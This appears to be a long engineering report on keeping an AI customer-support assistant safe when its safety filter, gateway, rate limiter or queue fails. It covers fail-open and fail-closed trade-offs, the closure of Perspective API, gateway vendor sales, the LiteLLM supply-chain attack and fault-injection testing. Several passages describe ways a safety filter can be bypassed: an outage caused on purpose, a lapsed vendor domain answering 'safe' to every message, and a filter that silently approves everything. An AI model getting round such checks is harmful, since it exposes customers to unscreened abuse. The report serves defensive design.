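If the gateway fails open, 1.7 million messages a day reach the model unscreened, including about 4,700 violations that the filter would have stopped. The assistant may appear to work better, since replies arrive slightly sooner without the check. If the gateway fails closed, it refuses every customer until an engineer intervenes. The quickest repair is to switch the filter off, which leaves the shop as exposed as if the gateway had failed open.

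After a vendor shuts down a service, a circuit breaker that tests it every 60 seconds will contact the dead address 1,440 times a day for as long as the gateway runs. An alert for when the breaker opens will fire once, on the first day, and look like the alert for any other outage. A second alert for when the breaker has stayed open for 24 hours would catch most shutdowns with few false alarms, because few outages last that long.

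The outcome can also depend on what the dead address returns. A retired server may send code 410, which means "permanently gone". LiteLLM's `unreachable_fallback` setting does not cover that code, so LiteLLM could block every message even if the shop had used the setting to fail open. In the same case, NeuralTrust's `fail_open` setting would let every message through. If a closed company lets its domain name lapse, a stranger can register it, collect the messages that gateways still send there, and answer "safe" to each one. The shop should delete the old address rather than rely on the breaker to avoid it.

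Some addresses keep working after the vendor withdraws the service behind them. From 1 December 2026, Google sends calls for its Gemini 2.5 Flash model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charges the new model's rates, according to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*. A company that had built a filter on the old model would keep getting normal-looking verdicts from a model it had never tested.

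### Perspective API's last year

Perspective API is a free service that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

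The service will stop after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons: advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool, and Jigsaw wants to work on new problems. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration, and it stopped taking requests for access and for higher quotas in February 2026. A customer who discovers in December that scoring a million old comments takes almost 12 days at one request a second can no longer ask for a faster rate.

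Discourse, which makes software for online forums, has an official plugin that sends posts to Perspective. It can warn people before they submit a toxic post and flag published posts for moderators. When a user asked on Discourse's own forum what to do about the closure, they were told to use the company's AI and automation features, in which a general language model sorts posts. This model follows written instructions, so the administrator has to put the community's standards into words instead of choosing a number. One administrator had already reported that Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community, which left Perspective as their only toxicity tool. Another user replied that this model was several versions old and suggested a current one.

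If a forum leaves the plugin switched on, the plugin will probably fail open. It flags a post when the post's score exceeds a threshold, so if no scores arrive, it flags nothing, and moderators would see what looks like an unusually quiet week.

### What researchers lost, and when they lost it

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen criticise it, and the other 223 fall into four groups:

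| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline to compare other toxicity detectors with | 83 |
| To grade or test language models | 61 |
| To measure behaviour online, such as political incivility | 50 |
| To filter the text that language models learn from | 29 |

After the closure, nobody will be able to check these scores by running the same text again, but the scores had already been shifting for years. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes, and announced updates only in a group that it said could not cover all of them. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language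 models on a well-known benchmark.

Retraining was reasonable because insults and coded language change, but not telling users about it caused harm. If the update had affected a website's comments as it affected those prompts, a site that had flagged 2% of comments would have flagged about 1% afterward, without changing its settings.

The scores were also hard to interpret at any one time. Jigsaw scaled them against a test set in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of comments with that score are toxic. The service processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

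*Bye Bye Perspective API*, a position paper, argues that a research field should own its measuring instruments. The evidence on unannounced updates supports this well but, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published Perspective's training data and its own tests for bias, so outsiders could find faults that they cannot look for in closed products.

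### Moving a threshold to a new filter

Several companies are now marketing to Perspective's customers. Moderation API's *Perspective API ends Dec 31. Here is the drop-in alternative* promises a move in under an hour and lists categories that match Perspective's one to one. An hour may be enough to change the code, but the new scores may not match Perspective's even where the category names do. Even Perspective's own models call for different thresholds. Discourse's plugin recommends about 0.9 for the standard model and accepts 0.7 for the "severe toxicity" model, which is less sensitive to friendly swearing.

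Suppose the invented shop also lets customers comment on its products, and hides comments that score above 0.8 on Perspective. That is 2% of them. On the replacement filter, 0.8 would hide 6%, three times as many. To find the threshold that hides 2%, the shop can do the following:

1. Take 100,000 logged comments, including the ones it hid.
2. Score all of them with both filters in the same week.
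3. Count the comments above 0.8 on the old filter, which gives 2,000.
4. Sort the new filter's scores from highest to lowest and read off the 2,000th. If it is 0.93, the new threshold is 0.93.

In general, if F_old(x) and F_new(x) are the shares of comments that score at or below x on each filter, the new threshold t is the score at which

F_new(t) = F_old(0.8)

Here both sides equal 0.98. The sample has to be large because flagged comments are rare. With 100,000 comments, the new threshold will hide between about 1.9% and 2.1% of similar traffic. With 1,000 comments, only 20 lie above the threshold, and the true share could be between about 1.1% and 2.9%. The shop should also match each language separately, since a filter that scores Hindi low and English high would otherwise hide almost nothing in Hindi and too much in English.

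Equal rates do not mean equal judgements. The two filters may hide the same number of comments and still disagree about which ones:

| | Old filter hides it | Old filter shows it |
|---|---|---|
| **New filter hides it** | 1,200 | 800 |
| **New filter shows it** | 800 | 97,200 |

The two filters agree on 98.4% of comments, but most of those are harmless. Of the 2,800 comments that at least one filter hides, only 43% are hidden by both.

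To find out which filter is better, people have to read the 1,600 comments on which the two disagree, which takes about nine hours at 20 seconds each. They can skip the rest, because a comment that both filters treat alike can't favour either. Say the reviewers judge 400 of the 800 comments that only the old filter hides to be abusive, but only 240 of the 800 that only the new one hides. Then, when both filters hide the same number of comments, the new one misses 160 more abusive comments and hides 160 more harmless ones. The shop could lower the new filter's threshold to catch 160 more abusive comments, though this would also hide more harmless ones, or it could try another vendor. Different review results could favour the new filter, and the extra comments it hides at a threshold of 0.8 might include abuse that Perspective never caught.

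The reviewers should also note whose comments the filters treat differently. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. A new filter with the same overall rate could flag a different group of customers too often instead.

The shop has to do all of this before 31 December. Old scores in its logs are a poor substitute for a side-by-side run, because an earlier version of Perspective may have produced them. Scoring 100,000 comments at one a second takes about 28 hours, so a shop that starts in early December can still finish in time. It would be better to run both filters on live comments for a few weeks, first with the old one making the decisions and then with the new one. This also reveals timeouts, rate limits and odd error formats while the shop can still fall back on the old filter.

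Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive as a fixed reference for comparing new filters with Perspective, but it contains record numbers and scores instead of the texts, and some of the original texts may have disappeared. A shop can't use it to match its own threshold, because its customers write different comments.

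### Three companies that changed hands

In 2026, buyers took over three companies that sell gateways or tools for recording what models do. None of the three announcements set a closing date.

Mintlify, a documentation software company, bought Helicone, which makes a gateway that also logs each call. In *Helicone Joins Mintlify*, Helicone co-founder Gottdank (2026) promised on 3 March to keep the service running "for the foreseeable future in maintenance mode", with security updates, bug fixes and support for new models. Gottdank says Helicone has 16,000 organisations as customers. Wang, a co-founder of Mintlify, added that the company would help every customer move to another platform. The offer suggests that Mintlify expects customers to leave, although nobody has told them when. Helicone was still running on 27 November, when outages.live's *Helicone* (2026) recorded a three-minute outage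 of its European service.

The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey's managed gateway. When it announced the deal on 30 April, Palo Alto Networks (2026) promised to keep supporting existing and new Portkey customers. Its completion notice of 29 May (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) does not repeat this promise and describes Portkey as the core gateway of Prisma AIRS, the buyer's own security platform. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing and Governing AI Agents At Scale Through A Unified AI Gateway* (2026) calls the combined product, now on general sale, "Prisma AIRS AI Gateway" throughout. The omission from the completion notice is weak evidence of a change of plan, and Portkey's service was still operating in late November. Tetrate, a competitor, expects the new owner to favour security features and to fold Portkey's pricing into larger bundles. It also points out that the core of Portkey's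 gateway is open source, so customers could run that part themselves.

The database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse, whose software records and evaluates model calls, in January. Langfuse had more than 2,000 paying customers, according to *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026) by Orrick, the law firm that represented it. In *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*, Clemens, Marc and Max (2026) told users that the roadmap would stay the same and that they could still run the software themselves. ClickHouse kept the open-source licence for the core features and kept the hosted version as a separate service. Ten months later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *ClickHouse expands with Xata deal into Postgres & AI* that Langfuse was adding its own gateway.

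| Product | Promise at the sale | Position in November 2026 | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicone | Maintenance mode, no end date | Running | Export data now and choose a replacement |
| Portkey | Support for existing and new customers | Running, and part of the buyer's platform | Ask for the support period in writing before renewing |
| Langfuse | Same roadmap, still open source | Running, with new features | Keep a recent export |

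The buyer's reason for the purchase seems to be a better guide to what happens to the product than the wording of the promises. Mintlify wanted Helicone's team for its own product, whereas ClickHouse bought a product that already ran on its database and that it could keep selling. But three cases in one year can't establish a rule, and the latest is less than a year old.

Leaving a gateway also takes more than changing an address. Langfuse's guide for Helicone customers says that switching the recording usually takes a day, but customers also have to export their saved prompts and past requests and translate the labels that identify users and sessions. The guide recommends exporting early, even for customers who need only some of the data. Langfuse gains from such moves, but the advice is sound because an export tool works only while the service behind it is running. Langfuse's recording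 happens outside the path of requests, so customers who also want routing like Helicone's need another gateway.

### Forty minutes that forced a removal

Users of LiteLLM had no notice on 24 March 2026, when an attacker uploaded two altered versions of the gateway, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and estimates that the versions stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The altered versions searched users' machines for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent these to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. LiteLLM suspects that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its releases.

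Installing version 1.82.8 was enough to expose a machine, even if no program ever loaded the gateway (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). LiteLLM also warned that the package could have been installed as part of other software, such as agent frameworks. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites 95 million downloads in the preceding month. At that average rate, there would be about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although automated systems make many of them and some would have fetched older, clean versions. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 that day to check, so a cautious user would go by that longer period.

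Removing the gateway would be the easier part of the repair for an affected company. A gateway holds the keys for every model provider the company uses, so engineers would have to replace all of those, plus the filter vendor's key and the database passwords. A backup route that calls a model directly would also be unsafe if its key was on the same machine.

Anyone who installed the newest version of LiteLLM during those 40 minutes got the altered one. Other customers avoided it because of practices that they or LiteLLM already followed. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package that includes everything the gateway needs, was unaffected because it fixes the exact version of each component. LiteLLM's hosted service was also unaffected.

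LiteLLM then paused new releases until 30 March while it checked its build process. For those six days, customers could stay on an older version (LiteLLM suggested 1.82.6 or earlier) but could not get fixes for other problems. Customers who went back further than 1.82.0 would have lost the default circuit breaker for Redis.

### What it costs to depend less on one vendor

A company can run the layer itself, use a model whose weights are public, arrange for a third party to hold a copy of the vendor's software, or keep a second vendor ready.

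| Measure | Helps against | Doesn't help against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | Closure of a hosted service | Abandoned software, altered updates | Servers, and staff to run and patch them |
| Open weights | Closure, unannounced retraining | New slang and new attacks | Computing power, and regular testing |
| Escrow | Closure, on the terms in the contract | Slow neglect after a sale | Fees, legal work, and a team able to run the software |
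| Second vendor | Closure or sudden removal of the first | An owner or supplier that both share | Extra fees, and a second threshold to maintain |

A team that self-hosts a layer no longer depends on the vendor's service, but it still depends on whoever maintains the software. Teams that run LLM Guard, the archived filter toolkit, get no more updates. The LiteLLM attack affected some self-hosting customers but not the hosted ones. Self-hosting protects a team best if the team keeps its own copies of the versions it uses and tests each update before installing it.

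Public weights let the shop freeze a filter, so a score of 0.93 will mean the same thing next year. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with public weights for new projects until a better tool exists, but find faults in all the current ones. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so the shop has to record each version of the prompt as well as the model. A frozen filter also becomes less effective as people invent new insults and new ways around filters, so the shop has to decide when to update it and then match its threshold again.

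In an escrow agreement, a third party holds the vendor's code and releases it to customers under agreed conditions. For a filter, the deposit must include the model's weights, since the code alone can't produce a score. A sale or a move to maintenance mode won't trigger the release if the conditions mention only bankruptcy. Users of a free service like Perspective can't get escrow because they have no contract to add it to. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions for the people who labelled its training data. This would serve the same purpose as escrow, but later and only if Jigsaw agrees. Handing a service to another organisation can also work. In 2022, Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

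Two vendors can also end up with one owner. By the end of May 2026, Palo Alto Networks owned both Protect AI, which made LLM Guard, and Portkey. A company that had chosen its filter from Protect AI and its gateway from Portkey, partly to spread the risk, would then have depended on a single owner for both layers.

For the assistant, running a second filter on a small sample of traffic is probably the best value. If the gateway sends it 1% of messages, or about 17,000 a day, the shop will have 100,000 pairs of scores within six days. If both vendors charge per message at similar prices, this adds about 1% to the cost of filtering. The shop can then keep a matched threshold ready instead of working one out against a deadline. It also needs the second vendor's written agreement to accept all 20 messages a second at short notice, because when a popular filter closes, its other customers will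 be asking the same few companies for capacity.

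## Should a missing layer fail open, fail closed or fail stale?

Whether a safety filter should fail open or closed depends on how common bad requests are and how much more harm it does to let one through than to refuse a good one. When 0.3% of requests break policy, failing closed does less harm than failing open only if letting a bad request through is more than about 332 times as harmful as refusing a good one. Falling back to a weaker filter or a smaller set of tools often does less harm than either.

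### What "safe" meant in 1975

The classic argument for failing closed is the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless it finds a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) credits the principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made ten years earlier.

Saltzer and Schroeder called a mistaken refusal safe because people detect it quickly. A user who can't open a file complains, and an engineer fixes the fault. A mistake that lets the wrong person in may go unnoticed in normal use. A safe refusal can still harm the person refused, and their paper lists an intruder preventing authorised people from using a system as one of three kinds of security violation. The paper also offers its principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

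The principle does not fit AI filters well. Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind lists of who may read which file, whereas a safety filter looks for bad messages and passes everything else. They warned against this design because its mistakes tend to let things through. The shop's gateway can reverse the default by forwarding a message only if the filter has returned an explicit "safe" verdict. The gateway then refuses the message if the filter crashes, returns an empty response or is skipped, though a filter that approves everything would still go unnoticed.

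### Cloudflare's order of preference

Companies that run large networks worry more that a fault in a minor component will take down everything behind it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes failing open or closed as a trade-off between security and reliability. After that outage, Cloudflare announced "fail-open" error handling for its critical components. If a configuration file was corrupt, the software would use a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

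Cloudflare's 2026 policy leaves more room for failing closed. Where possible, its software now uses the last configuration known to work. For other cases, its teams reviewed each way a product could fail and chose open or closed, depending on whether reduced service was better than none. They chose open for bot detection because a website without bot scores is more useful than one that is down.

Failing stale is a sensible first option because it often avoids having to choose between failing open and failing closed. Yesterday's bot rules still stop most bots and admit most people. But some old data is dangerous. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of a permission check, because the permission may have changed since. At the shop, last week's list of banned phrases is nearly as good as today's, but last week's list of employees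 could let a dismissed employee approve refunds.

### When refusing everyone costs less

Let p be the share of messages that break policy, H the harm from letting one of them through, and B the cost of refusing one good message. Failing open costs an average of pH per message, and failing closed costs (1 − p)B. Failing closed is therefore better when

H ÷ B > (1 − p) ÷ p

For the assistant, this is 0.997 ÷ 0.003, or about 332. The earlier figure of 370 refusals per violation was higher because it left out the violations that a working filter would have missed, which failing closed also stops. If each refusal costs the shop $1 in lost sales and goodwill, the assistant should fail closed when a bad message does more than $332 of harm.

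H is the harm that the rest of the chain doesn't prevent. If the output filter stops half of the bad replies, H is halved, and failing closed is justified only if a bad reply that reaches a customer does at least about $665 of harm.

Refusals can also hurt people, so B may be much more than a lost sale. Suppose a pharmacy runs a similar assistant, and one refusal in 10,000 leads to $50,000 of harm because a patient gets no answer about a dangerous combination of drugs. That adds $5 to the average cost of a refusal. With B at $6, failing closed is better only if H exceeds about $2,000. An error page with the pharmacist's phone number would cost almost nothing and might avoid most of this harm.

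### A weak filter in between

The shop could also keep a small filter on its own servers for use when the vendor's is down. Suppose it catches only 60% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate messages. For a one-hour outage, with H at $100 and B at $1, the results would be:

| Mode | Violations that get through | Legitimate messages refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 216 | 0 | $21,600 |
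| Local filter | 86 | 1,436 | About $10,100 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 71,784 | About $71,800 |

In general, if a filter catches a fraction r of violations and wrongly blocks a fraction w of good messages, it beats both other modes when H ÷ B lies between

w(1 − p) ÷ rp  and  (1 − w)(1 − p) ÷ (1 − r)p

For the local filter, these limits are about 11 and 814. Even a poor filter is thus the best choice over a wide range.

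The upper limit can also set an expiry date for old rules. Suppose a bad message does $1,000 of harm and the shop has a copy of the vendor's filter that no longer gets updates. The copy wrongly blocks 0.5% of good messages. It catches 90% of violations at first, but that rate falls by one percentage point a day as people find ways around it. After about 23 days it catches less than 67%, and from then on failing closed is cheaper than using the copy. The shop would have to measure the real rate of decline, which could be much faster or slower.

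### If people notice the outage

The figure of 0.3% comes from ordinary days, when a filter is running. Once people learn that it is down, more of them may try things it would have stopped. If p rises tenfold to 3%, the threshold between open and closed falls from 332 to about 32, and the local filter is best only between about 1 and 79. Failing closed then replaces the local filter as the cheapest option for a message that does $100 of harm. An attacker may also cause the outage. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that failing open then allows a safety bypass, while failing closed denies service to legitimate users.

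The local filter can help detect such a rise. On an ordinary day it would flag about 260 of the 12,000 messages that arrive in ten minutes, nearly all of them wrongly. With p at 3%, it would flag about 450. When an outage begins, the gateway could rely on the local filter, then switch to failing closed if the filter flagged more than 350 messages in ten minutes.

The calculation also assumes that an outage lasts equally long in every mode. But if a fail-open outage runs all weekend, like the earlier one with the expired key, and complaints end a fail-closed one in 40 minutes, the fail-open outage lasts 90 times as long. The threshold then drops from 332 to about 4 (332 ÷ 90), so failing open without an alarm is hard to justify even when each bad message does little harm. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people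 out but not in and sounds an alarm when it opens. A filter that can fail open likewise needs an alarm that goes off when it does.

### Three requests with different defaults

One product can use a different default for each kind of request. The figures below are invented, and the local filter is assumed to be equally accurate in every row:

| Request | Share that is bad | H | B | H ÷ B | Local filter is best between | Default |
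|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that an employee reads before sending | 0.3% | $2 | $1 | 2 | 11 and 814 | Open |
| A $60 refund | 2% | $60 | $2 | 30 | 1.6 and 120 | Local filter |
| Help with something that could kill many people | One in a million | $10 million | $1 | 10 million | 33,000 and 2.45 million | Closed |

A filter on drafted replies can fail open because the employee who reads each draft acts as a second filter. This works only if employees know the first filter is down, since people who are used to screened drafts may skim them.

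Refund requests are more often bad than ordinary chat requests because people can make money from them. That lowers both limits, but the local filter is still the cheapest of the three modes.

The last row applies to a general-purpose assistant more than to a shoe shop. Its H of $10 million represents a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to $100 billion of damage, and nobody can measure that chance. Failing closed remains best unless the chance is below about one in 41,000. An average in dollars also leaves out that death is irreversible, which is another reason to refuse. Without its filter, though, the assistant may be unable to tell which messages belong in this row. It would then have to refuse everything or send everything to a model that can't provide the dangerous help.

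### Limiters and queues

Running without a limiter does no harm until a surge arrives, so whether to fail open depends on how likely a surge is. If the assistant's limiter is down for 40 minutes and fails closed, it refuses 48,000 requests. If it fails open and no surge arrives, the shop loses none. But a surge could start a lasting overload, typically of 4 to 10 hours in the incidents Huang and colleagues studied. In a four-hour overload the shop would lose 288,000 requests, so failing open is better if the chance of such a surge is below 48,000 ÷ 288,000, or one in six. For a ten-hour overload, the chance would have to be below one in 15.

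The chance is far lower than that on a quiet night and may be higher on the day of a sale. If a surge broke the limiter, the chance is close to 100%.

A limit inside the gateway is better than either default. If the gateway runs as four copies, each can count its own traffic and pass at most 10 calls a second, which keeps the total within the model's limit of 40. This needs no outside service. When traffic is uneven, one copy will refuse some calls while another has room, but this does less harm than a lasting overload of the model.

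When a broker fails, its operator has to choose between repeating tasks and losing them. Suppose the shop's queue crashes with 100 refund tasks in an unknown state, five of which a worker has already paid. Resending them all pays five $60 refunds twice, which costs $300. Dropping them leaves 95 customers without refunds, and if each complaint takes $10 of staff time to sort out, that costs $950. Holding the tasks back is better only if a duplicate costs more than 95 ÷ 5 = 19 times as much as a lost task. A repeated $5,000 order to a supplier would cost more than that, so such tasks should wait until somebody has compared them with the payment records. If the payment service accepts idempotency keys, the shop can safely resend every refund.

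### Opposite defaults in Envoy and Kubernetes

Envoy, an open-source proxy that passes requests between services, refuses a request by default if the service that checks permissions is unavailable, according to its *External Authorization*. If the rate-limiting service doesn't respond, Envoy lets the request through by default. A copy of its programming reference on pkg.go.dev gives "false" as the default for `failure_mode_deny`, the setting that makes the proxy refuse traffic in that case. These defaults agree with the arithmetic above, because a missing permission check can expose data at once. Envoy's *Rate limit* also describes a counter of requests that went through because the limiter had failed, and an operator can attach an alarm to it.

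Envoy waits 20 milliseconds for the limiter by default, according to its *Rate limit (proto)*. At 20 requests a second, a hung limiter would almost never hold up more than one request at a time. But a surge may slow the limiter. If its answers then take 25 milliseconds, Envoy treats it as missing and lets everything through when the limit matters most.

Operators can also have Envoy refuse a set percentage of requests when the limiter is down, for example half. For a safety filter, such a mixture can't do less harm than the better of failing open and failing closed, because its harm is a weighted average of theirs. In an overload, a mixture can do better than either, because the damage begins only above the model's capacity. In a surge of 100 calls a second, refusing 60% would bring the load down to the 40 that the model can serve. At the normal 20 calls a second, the same setting would refuse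 12 calls a second that the model could have served.

Kubernetes, the cluster software involved in OpenAI's 2024 outage, lets operators add checks called admission webhooks. Before making a change, such as starting a program, Kubernetes sends the request to an outside service for approval. By default, it waits 10 seconds for an answer and then rejects the change, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. Some tools built on this system override the default. Gatekeeper, which enforces an organisation's policies, lets changes through when it is down and relies on a later audit to find any that broke the rules. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* describes the same choice for KEDA's own checks.

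Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends failing open for webhooks that modify requests, for example by filling in a missing setting. If one of these fails closed, it also blocks requests that needed no change. The document advises checking the final result separately. The policy then depends on that check, so the check should fail closed.

### Why strict layers get removed

A check that fails closed can block the repair of the system it protects. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* gives the example of an operator who deletes every machine in a cluster, including those running Gatekeeper. Adding a machine requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't start without a machine to run on. The operator can always delete the check to get out of this deadlock, because Kubernetes does not send changes to webhook settings through the webhooks.

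Something similar happened at Jetstack, a company that builds Kubernetes systems for customers. Engineers were upgrading a cluster that many teams used to test their applications. Egan, in *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, describes what followed:

1. One of the cluster's control servers had to update a setting as it started.
2. The update needed approval from a policy check that had stopped responding, so it timed out.
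3. The control server crashed and restarted repeatedly, and the working machines could no longer report that they were healthy.
4. An automatic repair system took the silence for a fault, and began to destroy and recreate the machines in an endless loop.

Every team lost service. The engineers restored it by deleting the check.

People under pressure tend to delete the check, which weakens the case for failing closed. Deleting it leaves the system open with no alarm and no end date, which is worse than a default that fails open and reports it. Jetstack later limited its check to the two types of resource that its policy covered, in the parts of the cluster that developers could use. Google Cloud now warns its Kubernetes customers about checks that have no working server behind them or that cover critical system resources. The shop could likewise apply its strictest default only to refunds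 and address changes, and give engineers a bypass that expires after an hour.

Making checks harder to delete is also risky. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, a design proposal, notes that a malicious or careless person with enough privileges can delete critical policies, and it proposes loading some of them from files that normal commands can't reach. That would stop an attacker from removing a check, but it would also have made it harder for Jetstack's engineers to remove theirs. Protected checks therefore need a narrow scope from the start.

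### Modes between open and closed

The shop can reduce what the product can do instead of switching it off entirely. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, each program should have only the access it needs for its job, which limits the damage from any error. The assistant does a smaller job during a filter outage, so it needs less access.

With read-only tools, the worker agents can look up orders but can't pay refunds or change addresses. This prevents most losses of money, but somebody could still read another customer's address, which is the violation the shop worries about most. The order lookup should therefore return only the signed-in customer's records. The shop should keep this rule on all the time, since it doesn't interfere with normal work.

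The gateway can send messages to a small model without tools, or to a set of fixed answers about opening hours and returns. H falls because the replacement has no access to private data, not because it is less capable. A small model with full access might be easier to trick than the usual one. For requests with catastrophic potential, however, using a model that lacks the relevant knowledge does reduce the harm.

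**Queuing for a person.** People can't screen the whole chat, since 20 messages a second at 30 seconds each would keep 600 reviewers busy, but they can review refund requests. If 1% of messages ask for a refund, 480 requests arrive during a 40-minute outage, which makes eight hours of work at a minute each. Delaying a refund by a day does little harm. At $30 an hour, each review costs 50 cents, while letting a refund through unchecked loses an average of 2% × $60 = $1.20. Ignoring the delay, review pays for itself if the reviewer catches at least 42% of the bad requests. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend requiring two keys held by different people or programs for sensitive actions, so that no single error can let one through. For large refunds, the shop could require a person's approval even when the filter works.

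### Fallbacks that fail when needed

All of these modes add code that runs only when something is wrong. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (Gabrielson, 2019) explains why Amazon almost never uses such code. It defines a fallback as a different mechanism for achieving the same result. Fallbacks are hard to test because engineers can't easily reproduce the conditions that trigger them. Their bugs can stay hidden for months or years, by which time the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works.

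A fallback caused an outage at Amazon in about 2001. The website had begun to show shipping speeds from a supply-chain database that was too slow for the site's traffic, so each web server had a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly, which worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and the combined queries locked up the database. The whole website went down, as did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds. LiteLLM's fallback from Redis to its main database carries the same risk.

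The delivery company DoorDash takes the opposite view. It recommends adding fallbacks because retries and healthy copies of a service can't help if the network link to them is broken, and it says a fallback ensures the call succeeds. AWS in effect holds that a fallback only improves the odds. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of fallback. One that returns a stored default depends on almost nothing else, while Amazon's moved a huge load to a database that couldn't handle it.

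The argument applies more strongly to the local filter, the weaker model and the backup route to a model provider than to failing closed or failing stale. A system that fails closed returns an error and leaves the caller to deal with it, which is one of the alternatives AWS prefers. Failing stale can also avoid running rarely used code. AWS sends login credentials to its rented servers ahead of time, and they stay valid for many hours. If the delivery system breaks, programs keep reading the local copy as they always do.

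AWS advises companies that can't avoid a fallback to run it all the time. The shop can send every message to both filters and log the local filter's verdicts without acting on them. When the vendor's filter fails, the gateway only has to start acting on the local verdicts, and the local filter's load doesn't change. Someone can also check the 60% and 2% figures by reading a sample of the log.

Logging doesn't test the switch itself. The shop could test it by letting the local filter decide for one minute a week, which would wrongly refuse about 24 customers and let through one or two violations. Those errors are worth accepting to find out on a quiet morning that the switch doesn't work. Engineers also need to practise using emergency access. Cloudflare secures its own systems with its own products, so a network-wide outage can lock its staff out of the tools they need for repairs. It has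 built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 of its staff practised using it on 7 April 2026.

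## How can failures be found in advance, and what do rules require?

Operators can find most of these failures in advance by deliberately causing them one at a time and measuring the effects on the rest of the system. If a filter starts approving everything between tests, it raises no alarm, so operators also have to keep sending it messages that a working filter must block. The law requires little of this. Of the rules discussed below, only the EU's rules for financial firms require tested plans for leaving a vendor.

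Causing failures on purpose is called fault injection. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes a stricter form, chaos engineering, in which engineers predict how a live system will respond to a fault, cause the fault and compare the result with the prediction. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them automatically.

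### Sixteen tests for the support assistant

The shop should start with a copy of the assistant, simulated customers and a payment service in test mode. The simulated customers send 20 requests a second. Engineers write the 0.3% that break policy themselves, so they know which messages the filter should stop. Each of the four kinds of middleware gets four faults:

| Component | Cut off | Slow | Wrong answers | Address removed for good |
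|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limiter | Stop it during a surge | Delay each answer by a second | Allow every call, then refuse every call | Delete its address |
| Gateway | Stop every copy | Hold each reply for 30 seconds | Return a success code with an empty reply | Delete its address and cancel its keys |
| Safety filter | Block the connection to the vendor | Hold each verdict for 30 seconds | Answer "safe" to everything | Return code 410 |
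| Queue | Stop it while workers hold tasks | Delay acknowledgements by 90 seconds | Deliver tasks twice, or with half the text missing | Delete the queue |

The first three faults last ten minutes each, and the engineers keep measuring for another 30 minutes because an overload can continue after its cause ends. The limiter tests need a surge, such as 100 calls a second for 60 seconds, because the model can handle 20 calls a second without a limiter.

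Ready-made tools can cause some of these faults in systems that run on Kubernetes. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) lists the open-source Chaos Mesh and LitmusChaos and the commercial Gremlin. Chaos Mesh can disrupt servers' programs, networks, storage and clocks. To simulate wrong answers, the shop needs a small program that replaces the component and returns prepared responses.

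Four measurements cover most of what can go wrong:

| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Goodput | Requests answered correctly within 30 seconds, per second |
| Time to recover | From the end of the fault until goodput has stayed at 98% of normal for two minutes |
| Share of traffic unchecked | Messages that reached the model without a verdict, divided by all messages that reached it |
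| Duplicated actions | Payments made, minus the number of returns that earned one |

If the filter is cut off and the gateway fails open, goodput should stay near 20 and the unchecked share should rise to 100%. If the gateway fails closed, both should drop to zero. The test passes if the result matches the default the shop chose. When the stand-in filter labels every message "safe", the unchecked share stays at zero because every message has a verdict, and only the messages that engineers wrote to break policy reveal the fault.

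When an address is removed for good, the shop can measure how long it takes someone to learn that the loss is permanent and how long it takes to put the replacement into service. It can't measure recovery time, because the address never comes back. The test has to run for more than a day to check the alert that fires when a circuit breaker has stayed open for 24 hours.

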